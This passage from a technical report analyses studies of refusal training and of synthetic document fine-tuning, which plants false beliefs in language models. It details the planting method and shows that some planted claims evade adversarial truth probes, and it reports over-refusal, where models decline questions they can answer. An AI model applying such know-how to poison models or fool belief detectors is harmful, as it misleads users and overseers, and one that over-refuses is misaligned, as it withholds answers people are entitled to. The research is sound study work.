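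Some over-refusal comes from a general habit of refusing. Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on refusal data that contained more refusals and was built for a different model, Baichuan2. The share of correct answers fell to 8.85%, and on 36.37% of all test questions the model knew the answer but refused to give it. A further stage of training, called direct preference optimisation, used pairs of responses to teach the model to prefer the right answer to a refusal when it knew the answer, and a refusal to its own wrong answer when it did not. This undid much of the damage, bringing correct answers back to 39.30%, but the share of justified refusals fell from 46.19% to 38.59%.

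Zhu and colleagues propose two further causes. The first, static conflict, arises when the model represents two questions similarly but is trained to refuse one and answer the other. They compared the model's internal representations and found that many of the questions it was trained to refuse had a very similar neighbour among the known ones. The second, dynamic conflict, is the one relevant to correcting errors. It arises when the model becomes able to answer a question during training, but training still teaches it to refuse because the developer fixed the labels beforehand.

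### Knowledge flow

To look for such changes, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions for which it already gave the right option a probability of at least 0.99, a method they call rehearsal training. The questions and their correct answers came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The researchers then measured how the probability of the right option had changed on all 14,042 MMLU questions, and they call these changes knowledge flow. The right option had started below 0.5 on 5,175 questions, none of which were in the training set, and its probability rose on 3,571 of them (69%).

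They did the same with TriviaQA and varied the amount of training. The score was the share of ten sampled answers that were right.

| Questions | Number trained on | Began below 0.5 | Of these, rose | Rises from 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 5,175 | 3,318 (64.1%) | 1,494 |
| MMLU | 500 | 5,175 | 3,252 (62.8%) | 2,056 |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 5,175 | 3,571 (69.0%) | 1,169 |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 5,175 | 3,551 (68.6%) | 838 |
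| TriviaQA | 200 | 42,457 | 5,102 (12.0%) | 4,086 |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 42,457 | 5,034 (11.9%) | 4,154 |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 42,457 | 5,061 (11.9%) | 4,158 |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 42,457 | 9,553 (22.5%) | 1,749 |

These figures are weak evidence that refusal data corrects errors. The most obvious reason is that the rehearsal set contained right answers the model already gave, and no refusals.

A rise in the right option's probability also doesn't always correct the answer. If the probability goes from 0.05 to 0.15, the model still picks another option. The model may already have answered some questions that began below 0.5 correctly, since 0.4 can be the highest of four probabilities. The 3,571 rises cover a quarter of all MMLU questions, so accuracy would have risen by 25 points if each had corrected an answer and the model had lost nothing elsewhere. When Zhu and colleagues trained the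 same model on 5,000 MMLU questions with their true answers, its accuracy on other MMLU questions went from 66.8% to 69.5%. That was a different training run, but it suggests that few of the rises were corrections.

Flatter probabilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model gives a wrong option 87% and the right one 4%, with the rest shared between the other two. If training makes the model less confident by halving the differences between its underlying scores, the wrong option falls to 60% and the right one rises to 13%, even though the model has learned nothing about the question. On questions the model had right, the same change would lower the right option's probability. This fits the MMLU counts well, since that probability rose on only 1,169 of the 8,867 questions where it began at 0.5 or above.

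Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to be higher when measured again. Chance alone would cause a good deal of this on TriviaQA. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, ten samples have a 60% chance of containing no right answer, and ten new samples have a 40% chance of containing at least one. About 24% of such questions would therefore go from zero to a higher score without any training. Sampling noise would also explain why the share of rises stayed at 12% when the training set grew from 200 questions to 3,000. The jump to 22.5% at 8,000 looks more like a real effect of training. But rises from the upper group fell by more than half at the same point, which is again what flattening would produce.

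On MMLU, Zhu and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model, so there is no sampling noise. But a probability may be low partly because of quirks in the prompt or the weights, and any small change to the weights could remove some of them. Repeating the count after training on unrelated text would help test this. If probabilities also rose on 60% of the questions where they had been low, the knowledge flow would have little to do with what the model knows.

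### How one example moves another answer

Training a model on one question can change its answer to another. Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024) gives a short derivation showing when this happens. Zhu and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that knowledge shifts during training.

Take a training question $u$ with target answer $t$, and some other question $x$. To keep things simple, treat each answer as a single choice from a list. The model computes a score for every answer, $z(x)$, and turns the scores into probabilities, $\pi(x)$. For the training question, the gap between what the target demands and what the model now gives is

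$$r = e_t - \pi(u)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for the target and 0 for all other answers. Let $J(u)$ be the matrix that records how each score for $u$ responds to each weight. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, J(u)^\top r$$

The other question uses the same weights, so its scores move too. For a small step,

$$\Delta z(x) \approx J(x)\,\Delta\theta = \eta \, K(x,u)\, r, \qquad K(x,u) = J(x)J(u)^\top$$

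The probabilities must still sum to one, so what counts for each answer is how far its score moves compared with the average, weighted by the current probabilities:

$$\Delta \log \pi(a \mid x) \approx \Delta z_a(x) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid x)\, \Delta z_b(x)$$

Ren and Sutherland write the last step as a matrix, $A(x) = I - \mathbf{1}\,\pi(x)^\top$, which gives the whole formula in one line:

$$\Delta \log \pi(x) \approx \eta \, A(x)\, K(x,u)\, r$$

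The effect on the other question depends on how wrong the model is on the training question ($r$), how much the two questions depend on the same weights ($K$), and how the model currently divides probability among the possible answers to the other question ($A$). In the lookup-table account, $K$ reduces to the overlap between the two questions' keys, which Kaplan and colleagues used to explain why a made-up city interferes with Milan.

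Suppose refusal data teaches the model to answer "I don't know" when asked where Marrant was born. The model currently gives Brussels 70%, Ghent 20% and "I don't know" 10%, so the gap $r$ is −0.7 for Brussels, −0.2 for Ghent and +0.9 for the refusal. The data does not include the same question about a colleague of hers, who was also born in Ghent. For the colleague, the model gives Brussels 60%, Ghent 30% and the refusal 10%. If $\eta K$ is 0.5 and we repeat the same push, the colleague's answers change as follows.

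| Training steps | Brussels | Ghent | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| 2 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 26% | 27% | 47% |

(In a real run, $r$ would shrink as the model learned the refusal, so later steps would push less.)

After one step, the right answer, Ghent, has become more likely even though training did not teach it, because training on the refusal mainly lowers the probability of Brussels, the wrong answer that the two questions share. By the third step, Ghent is more likely than Brussels, but the refusal is more likely than either, so the model goes from a wrong answer to a refusal without ever giving the right one. A count like that of Zhu and colleagues would record a rise in the first step, even though the model corrected nothing.

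The push does not depend on whether the model's answer is correct. If the colleague had been born in Brussels, the same table would show the model losing a correct answer, which is how over-refusal arises. Static conflict also follows from the formula, because when two questions have a large $K$ and opposite targets, training on each one pulls the other's answer away from its target.

Another doubt about rehearsal training is that much of what the model learned may have been how to answer in a particular format. The formula implies that training should hardly change a model that already gives the right option a probability of 99%, because $r$ is then close to zero. But Zhu and colleagues selected the questions with a prompt that contained five worked examples, and trained on them without any. The model was probably less certain without the examples, which would leave more for training to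 change. Learning the format could improve its answers to other questions without changing what it knows about them.

### Correct answers before and after

A better test is whether models give more right answers after actual refusal training. Zhu and colleagues built standard refusal data using Zhang and colleagues' method, with four refusals for every question answered. They compared training on this data with training on randomly chosen questions and their true answers, and with their own method, CRaFT.

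CRaFT tries to remove both kinds of conflict. It drops any missed question whose score rose during rehearsal training, since the model might be about to learn it. From the remaining missed questions, it chooses refusal examples from those the model answers with the least certainty, and pairs them with the known questions it answers with the most certainty.

The table gives correct answers as a share of all questions, including those the model refused. ARC-c is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and Natural Questions consists of real Google searches. Neither was used in training.

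| Model and test | Before | True answers | Standard refusal data | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 45.6% | 46.9% | 44.5% | 43.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B, ARC-c | 53.9% | 54.5% | 55.8% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.0% | 48.6% | 41.3% | 38.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, Natural Questions | 29.3% | 18.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 66.8% | 69.5% | 63.9% | 53.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-c | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
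| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.8% | 55.0% | 45.4% | 43.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 21.0% | 17.2% | 19.0% |

Standard refusal data lowered the number of correct answers in seven of the eight comparisons. Refusals don't explain all of the loss. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, training on true answers also made the models lose many correct answers, as expected from the experiments in the previous section.

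The exception is LLaMA2-7B on ARC-c, where correct answers rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. The test has 1,172 questions, so this is a gain of 22, and at least 22 answers must have changed from wrong to right. Both models answered the same questions, so whether chance could explain the gain depends on how many answers switched in either direction. If $k$ answers switched, chance alone would typically produce an imbalance of $\sqrt{k}$, so a gain of 22 would be significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 125 answers had switched. Zhu and colleagues don't report that number.

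There are other reasons to doubt the gain. One small rise among eight comparisons is unsurprising, and LLaMA3-8B's score fell on the same test. The prompts also differed, because only the trained model was told that it could decline. The refusal data also included 1,000 known questions with correct answers, which could have helped the model with multiple-choice questions in general.

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, yet it produced fewer correct answers than standard refusal data in seven of the eight comparisons. Zhu and colleagues rate it higher because of how they score the models. Their measure, with $c$ and $w$ for the shares of right and wrong answers after training and $c_0$ and $w_0$ for the shares before, works out as

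$$\text{score} = c - w\,\frac{c_0}{w_0}$$

A model that refuses the same share of its right and wrong answers scores zero. LLaMA3-8B began with about two right answers on MMLU for every wrong one, so avoiding one wrong answer makes up for losing two right ones. Standard refusal data left 21.6% wrong answers and CRaFT left 9.6%, so CRaFT scored 34.0 against 20.4. The score is a reasonable way to value caution, but a higher score doesn't show that the model kept more of its knowledge available.

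Zhang and colleagues provide something closer to a count of corrected answers. For the version of their method that replaces missed answers with refusals, they checked how the untrained model had done on exactly those questions that the trained model chose to answer. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B answered 44.11% of 5,584 test questions after training and got 85.95% of them right. The untrained model had got 72.23% of the same questions right. In numbers of questions, that is roughly:

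| | Untrained model | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, among the 2,463 questions the trained model answered | 1,779 | 2,117 |
| Right, among the 3,121 it refused | 331 | 0 |
| Right in total | 2,110 | 2,117 |

So at least 338 wrong answers became right, and the model refused almost the same number of questions that it had answered correctly before training. Accuracy on the answered questions was higher after training in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test that Zhang and colleagues report. Both exceptions involved the smallest model, tested on subjects absent from its training data.

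The refusals probably did not cause these corrections. The trained model answered only some of the questions, and these would tend to be the ones where its new answer was good, so the comparison favours it. The training data also contained right answers to the known questions, which showed the model what a suitable answer looks like for each kind of question. This probably matters a lot on ParaRel, where the scoring program looks for the answer in the first few words of the response. Training on true answers alone raised the model's accuracy on the whole test from 37.79% to 63.72%. Compared with that model, the one trained on refusals gave about 1,440 fewer right answers and 1,680 fewer wrong ones.

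The best evidence would be a table that sorts questions by their outcome before and after training. Zhu and colleagues print two such tables to explain their score, but the models in them are hypothetical. To isolate the effect of refusals, a researcher would also need to leave the known answers out of the training data, or keep them fixed while varying the number of refusals.

### Facts that were never in the training data

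The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues measures more cleanly whether fine-tuning corrects answers it doesn't teach, because the test facts never appeared in training. The test set included 1,856 weakly known facts and 3,462 unknown ones, so any correct answer about these facts after training was one the model had not usually given before.

| Facts in the training set | Weakly known, early stopping | Weakly known, 50 epochs | Unknown, early stopping | Unknown, 50 epochs |
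|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Maybe known only | 12.1% | 12.9% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Weakly known only | 8.6% | 17.2% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Unknown only | 6.5% | 12.2% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Natural mixture | 14.1% | 14.8% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

At early stopping, the models correctly answered 6.5% to 14.1% of the weakly known questions (about 120 to 260) and 0.4% to 1.8% of the unknown ones. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out some right answers that a model already has, but it produces hardly any that the model had never given. This is expected if the training changes how the model uses its knowledge without adding to it.

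Even the weakly known figures may overstate the effect of training. A fact counted as weakly known if none of ten prompts produced it as the greedy answer, and for some of these facts an eleventh prompt might have succeeded without any training. But this can't explain the differences between training sets, since all the models were tested on the same questions. Training on the natural mixture brought out more than twice as many weakly known facts as training on the unknown set, so the choice of training data matters.

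Longer training increased some of these figures, but the model trained on unknown facts lost about seven correct answers for each one it gained. Between early stopping and 50 epochs, it gained about 106 weakly known answers and 90 unknown ones, and lost about 980 highly known answers and 440 maybe known ones. A researcher who counted only the questions that began wrong would find nearly 200 corrections and miss the losses.

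### Change and selection

Gekhman and colleagues also tried refusal data in a small side experiment. They took the training set that was half known and half unknown, and replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the same set with its true answers answered every question and got 43.0% right.

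The apparent accuracy gain of almost 19 points compares two percentages with different denominators. Over all 10,481 questions, the refusal model was right on only 36.3% (0.618 × 0.587).

| At early stopping | True answers | "I don't know" for unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,507 | 3,802 |
| Wrong | 5,974 | 2,350 |
| Refused | 0 | 4,329 |

The refusal model gave about 700 fewer right answers and 3,600 fewer wrong ones than the other model. Selection alone can account for its higher accuracy, without any corrected answers. The table would look the same if the refusal model had refused a group of questions of which the other model got 16% right, and given the same answers as the other model to the rest. Some answers may also have changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, but we can't tell because Gekhman and colleagues report only totals.

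Refusals reduced the damage from long training. After 50 epochs, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%. The refusal model answered slightly fewer questions by then, so its right answers fell from 36.3% of the test to 34.4%, a loss of 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the model trained on true answers. The damage was probably smaller because a model that learns one phrase for all the unknown questions doesn't have to store thousands of new facts. For someone who wants to avoid false statements, this is a good trade. But the unknown half of the data corrected nothing, since it no longer contained any answers.

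### Errors that resist refusal

Refusal training also works better on some errors than on others. Cheang and colleagues separated wrong answers that depend strongly on the subject's name from those that don't, and tried to train models to refuse each kind while keeping their correct answers. Models learned to refuse 82% of the errors that didn't depend strongly on the name, but only 33% of those that came from an association with it, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago. The models that refused only 33% had been trained to refuse that kind of error, so a lack of suitable examples can't be the reason.

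Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's internal states, which are nearly the same for errors of association as for correct recall. In the formula, $K$ is large between the two. Training the model to refuse instead of answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace also makes it more likely to refuse questions it would answer correctly, while training on correct answers has the opposite effect.

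This limits refusal training most on the subjects people are likely to ask about. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were errors unconnected with the name and 1% were errors of association. For the most-viewed subjects, 34% were errors unconnected with the name and 14% were errors of association. A model trained to refuse would therefore become much more cautious about obscure people but keep many of its mistakes about famous ones.

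Methods that choose refusals by uncertainty may also miss falsehoods that the model holds. CRaFT starts with the wrongly answered questions whose answers are least consistent and stops when it has enough, so a question that Model C answers with "Brussels" ten times out of ten comes last and may be left out. Leaving out such questions makes the training signal cleaner and may be one reason CRaFT reduces errors as much as it does, but the training then doesn't correct the wrong answer or teach the model to doubt it.

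## Training on many documents that assert a fact

Training a model on a question and its answer corrects little beyond the forms of the fact that the examples cover. Synthetic document fine-tuning is meant to cover far more of them. A developer has one language model write thousands of articles, reports and textbook passages that all treat a claim as true, then trains another model to predict their text. This resembles the way a model first learns facts, from many documents that mention them for different reasons. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in detail by planting false claims, so its results are only indirect evidence about correcting errors.

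### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes background, supporting evidence and consequences, which keeps the documents from contradicting one another. For example, documents asserting that gravity weakens with the cube of distance might give different answers about whether the length of the Earth's year changes, unless the description specifies this.

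A model then lists types of document, proposes specific documents of each type, and writes them. Finally, it criticises and revises each one. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens. The 20 million tokens cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5 and would have cost about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

They put a short tag at the top of every document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model that had already learned to work as a chat assistant, using LoRA. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ after the tag, the loss is

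$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid \text{tag}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This loss is computed on every token of the document, whereas in question-answer training it is usually computed only on the answer. The tag is masked, so the model receives it as input but is not trained to produce it.

Models trained on the documents alone brought up the planted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The tag and the web pages address this side effect. The model can learn that such text follows the tag, and it can learn from the web pages that most text is about other things. The final models still mentioned their subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

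### Twenty-four false claims

The claims came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted not to) |
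| Event after the cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |

Slocum and colleagues compared document training with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weight matrices directly. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) arguing for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit accepts only single-sentence facts, so they split each description into sentences.

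They measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. In most of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether an answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded unclear answers. With $f$ answers fitting the false claim and $t$ fitting the truth,

$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{f}{f+t}$$

The rate leaves out unclear answers, so if 40 answers in 100 fit the false claim, 10 fit the truth and 50 are unclear, the rate is 80%. Leaving them out matters most for events after the cutoff. The original model refused to answer about half of the direct questions about these events, compared with a fifth after training. It also tended to favour the false versions, because the real events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and in the false versions they hadn't happened.

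### Using a claim that nobody mentions

Three tests checked whether the model would apply a claim when it wasn't asked about it directly. One claim was that bakers recommend 450°F for cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In the first test, the model did tasks where the temperature mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, it answered questions about the claim's consequences, such as what safety rules a bakery kitchen needs. In the third, it made rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

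Document training and prompting both led the model to apply most of the claims in these tests, but worked less well for egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. One subtle claim was that Dr Elena Marconi, an invented researcher, had discovered that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the document-trained model recommended them and cited Marconi's research. The AlphaEdit model gave general arguments for both options without mentioning the discovery. Document-trained models were also as likely to assert planted claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the training documents were in English.

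The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed to connect one subject to one new object. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding that context makes the edit less precise. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each fact, but this didn't consistently improve the results. Their result is good evidence that AlphaEdit can't plant a complicated story in a model, but it is less informative about whether AlphaEdit could correct a single fact such as a birthplace.

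### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

A model might repeat a planted claim but drop it as soon as someone objects. To test for this, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns.

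Document-trained models kept most of their planted claims in all three tests, while prompted models gave them up much more often. After the warning about false training, the document-trained model still stated that the Kansas amendment had passed. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly stated that voters had defeated it.

Claude's arguments in the debate may have been fairly easy to withstand, at least in the published Kansas example. Claude objected that a narrow 52–48 result could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, but never told the document-trained model the real outcome. Belief in the planted claims fell much further when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a detailed false account swayed the original model about as easily. So the planted claims were about as easy to revise as the model's genuine knowledge, and a corrected model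 might return to its old error after reading one persuasive web page.

Egregiously false claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In this report's terms, training had masked the correct law without overwriting it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They told it to look for contradictions with other facts and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens (about 900 words). It changed its position during reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but still settled on 450°F. Beyond 1,200 tokens it only repeated itself, so the test can't show how a model that uses long reasoning better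 would respond.

Document-trained models were probably not just playing along with the claims, at least for two grades of claim: subtle claims and events before the cutoff. The researchers told a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that a claim was true, then gave it situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For those two grades, it dropped the claim much more often than a document-trained model did.

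### Reading truth from activations

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model still represents the old fact as true. A truth probe, like the one Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used, can test for this. For a statement with activations $h$ (the numbers the model computes while processing it), the probe calculates

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from training on statements known to be true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained their ordinary probes on 200 such statements about unrelated subjects. Each statement put something described in a short text into a category, such as company, artist or plant, and the category was either right or wrong. They then applied the probes to the planted claims and the facts these had replaced.

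After document training, the probes usually classified the planted claim as true and the old fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompting produced the same result, but prompted models gave up their claims easily under pressure, so a "true" reading evidently doesn't mean the model will keep a claim. It may only show what the model is treating as true in the current context.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) offer another interpretation. They suggest that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, and argue that it may be impossible in principle to determine what current models believe. If they are right, the probe could be correct about both models, with one holding the claim more firmly than the other.

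Adversarial probes are a stricter test. Researchers train them on planted falsehoods labelled as false, to find any direction in the activations that separates these from genuine truths. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not planted. A probe with thousands of weights can separate almost any small set of examples, so they trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

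These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but they failed on all the claims about events after the cutoff and on three of the five about events before it. No linear probe could distinguish the activations for those claims from the activations for genuine knowledge.

When the adversarial probe sees both the old fact and the planted one, it can often identify the old fact, so training has left some trace of which is original, but that trace may have nothing to do with truth. Slocum and colleagues examined what one probe had learned and found that it responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal or unsurprising a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The researchers therefore argue that distinguishing a planted claim from genuine knowledge does not show that the model disbelieves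 the claim.

Their argument is sound, and the planted true facts partially support it. The researchers included these facts to stop the probes from just detecting synthetic training. When they removed them, the probes caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff, so document training must leave traces that are unrelated to truth. However, this doesn't show that the old fact is gone. A probe can only distinguish between answers it is given, whereas the recovery methods used on edited models, such as a trained prefix, are designed to make the model produce the old answer itself. Those methods would be a better test of overwriting.

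### Why variety matters more than credibility

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were only paraphrases of the original description. A model trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as one trained on more varied documents, but much worse on consequences and estimates.

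Under the lookup-table account of storage, variety matters because each setting gives the model a different key to the same fact. A recipe, an oven manual and a safety report each train the model to retrieve the baking temperature from a different key, while paraphrases of one paragraph mostly train the same few keys.

Consistency between documents also had a large effect, which follows from the loss. Suppose a share $q$ of the documents give 450°F in some context and the rest give 350°F. If the model assigns 450°F a probability $p$, its average loss at that point is

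$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If a fifth of the documents contradict the claim, the model does best by giving the contradictory answer a fifth of the time. Clear, direct statements of the claim helped too, while making the documents look realistic made little difference.

The documents' apparent credibility hardly mattered. Results were nearly the same whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer. The training loss may explain why credibility had so little effect. A model can learn to trust some sources more than others when they disagree, but here every document supported the same claim, so knowing the source didn't help the model predict the answer. Credibility might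 matter more if reliable and unreliable sources in the collection contradicted each other.

Some documents opened with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice reduced the model's belief in egregious claims but hardly affected its belief in the others, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

One change did prevent the model from learning the claims. The researchers trained it on chats instead of documents, with a system prompt that gave the false description and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt for testing, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the training affected the role the model was playing rather than its behavior outside that role. The update formula may also help explain the result. The prompt already let the model predict most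 of the answers, so the gap $r$ between the target and its own output was small. This can't be the whole reason, because a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents did not fully prevent learning.

The number of documents needed depends on the claim. Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious claims. For example, belief in the claim that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000. Using fewer documents reduced belief in more plausible claims only slightly.

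The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. It accounted for close to 60% of the variation between claims on most tests, and was a better predictor than the model's ratings of how plausible each claim was.

### Claims that depend on the prompt

Document training normally needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a special field of its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its own fact in that field. They then filled the field with facts the model had not seen in training.

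A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came with the first 100 facts, which suggests that much of the training taught the model how to treat the field. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, usually acted on the facts but usually cited the prompt when it did, so its belief rate stayed at 0.2 or below.

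Sutradhar and Roger examined the smaller models' middle-layer activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. They applied the lens just after the model had processed the fact and counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken".

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
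| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | False | 0.013 |

By this measure, both kinds of training removed the signs of rejection. But the last model kept a false fact through two rounds of objections in only 47% of conversations, and the number of falsity words didn't predict which facts it would keep (correlation 0.03). Like the ordinary truth probe, the lens seems to measure whether the model accepts a fact at that moment, not how firmly it will hold to that fact.

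Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt then raised the 47% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt.

With suitable training settings and ordinary chats in the training mixture, the model's belief in the false facts stayed at its original level when the field was absent. The same weights therefore produced either answer, depending on the prompt. Used to correct errors, this method would mask them, since the old answer would return whenever the prompt lacked the correction.

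### How long a new fact lasts and where it leaks

The Outlandish experiments tested how learning a single strange text affects a model's other answers. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into a model's training data, then continued training on other text. Facts that contradicted common knowledge lasted for tens of thousands of training steps, much longer than mundane facts or randomly scrambled text, and had more influence on answers to logically unrelated questions. A series of sparse updates, which change only some of the weights, could largely erase these effects.

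Correcting a settled error also contradicts what the model has learned, so the correction might last well too, unless the effect occurs only when the contradicted claim is as well supported as common knowledge.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied the leakage in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts. Each text ended in one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. One associated joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers inserted each text separately into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, then compared the model's answers before and after.

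After learning the vermilion text, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word for sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_j)}\right]$$

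where the $X_j$ are openings of other sentences on the same theme. Because this is a ratio, a high score doesn't always mean a visible change. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 and will still almost never appear. The polluted-water answer shows that the effect was sometimes large enough to notice.

Priming, in which the training text affects the model's other answers, depended on the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the original text before training. It occurred mainly when that probability was below about one in a thousand. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

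Part of the reason may be that a surprising word needs more training. To raise an answer from probability $p$ to one half, training must increase its score, relative to the alternatives, by

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The increase is 2.2 for a starting probability of 10%, 6.9 for one in a thousand and 9.2 for one in ten thousand. If a fixed fraction of each increase carries over to other questions about colour, the leak should grow as the starting probability falls. But the formula predicts a gradual rise, so it doesn't explain the threshold near one in a thousand.

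Sun and colleagues reduced priming by 50–95% with two methods, while the model still learned the new text. One rewrites the text so that it leads up to the surprising word more gradually. The other discards the largest weight changes from each update, which is unexpected because methods that prune updates usually keep the largest changes.

Training a model on documents about a single false fact can also make it more likely to judge other invented things real. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 models trained this way whether invented things were real, including a mineral called "orrenite" and a river called the Ondari. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, and the trained models gave it 34.3%. The trained models' confidence in real things didn't fall, and their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the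 problem. For the model trained to accept facts from its prompt, the figure was 11.6%.

### Correcting an error instead of planting one

None of these experiments started with an error that a model already had. Slocum and colleagues planted some true facts, but only as a control for their probes. Their results are still fairly encouraging for correction, because document training failed mainly when a claim contradicted a great deal of other knowledge, and a true birthplace contradicts much less. The closest comparison is with the claims about events before the training cutoff, where document training replaced a true outcome that the model could have learned from real news reports. It should therefore also be able to replace an isolated falsehood that has no better support.

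Some falsehoods are connected to others, however. Success depended on how probable the new claim was under the original model, and that probability reflects what the model has learned, true or false. Model C always gives Brussels as Ilse Marrant's birthplace, so the correct answer, Ghent, may be as improbable under the model as some of the false claims. If the model's outputs also describe her attending a Brussels school and growing up in a Brussels suburb, a correction that mentions only her birthplace conflicts with those details. The description used to generate the documents would have to correct them too.

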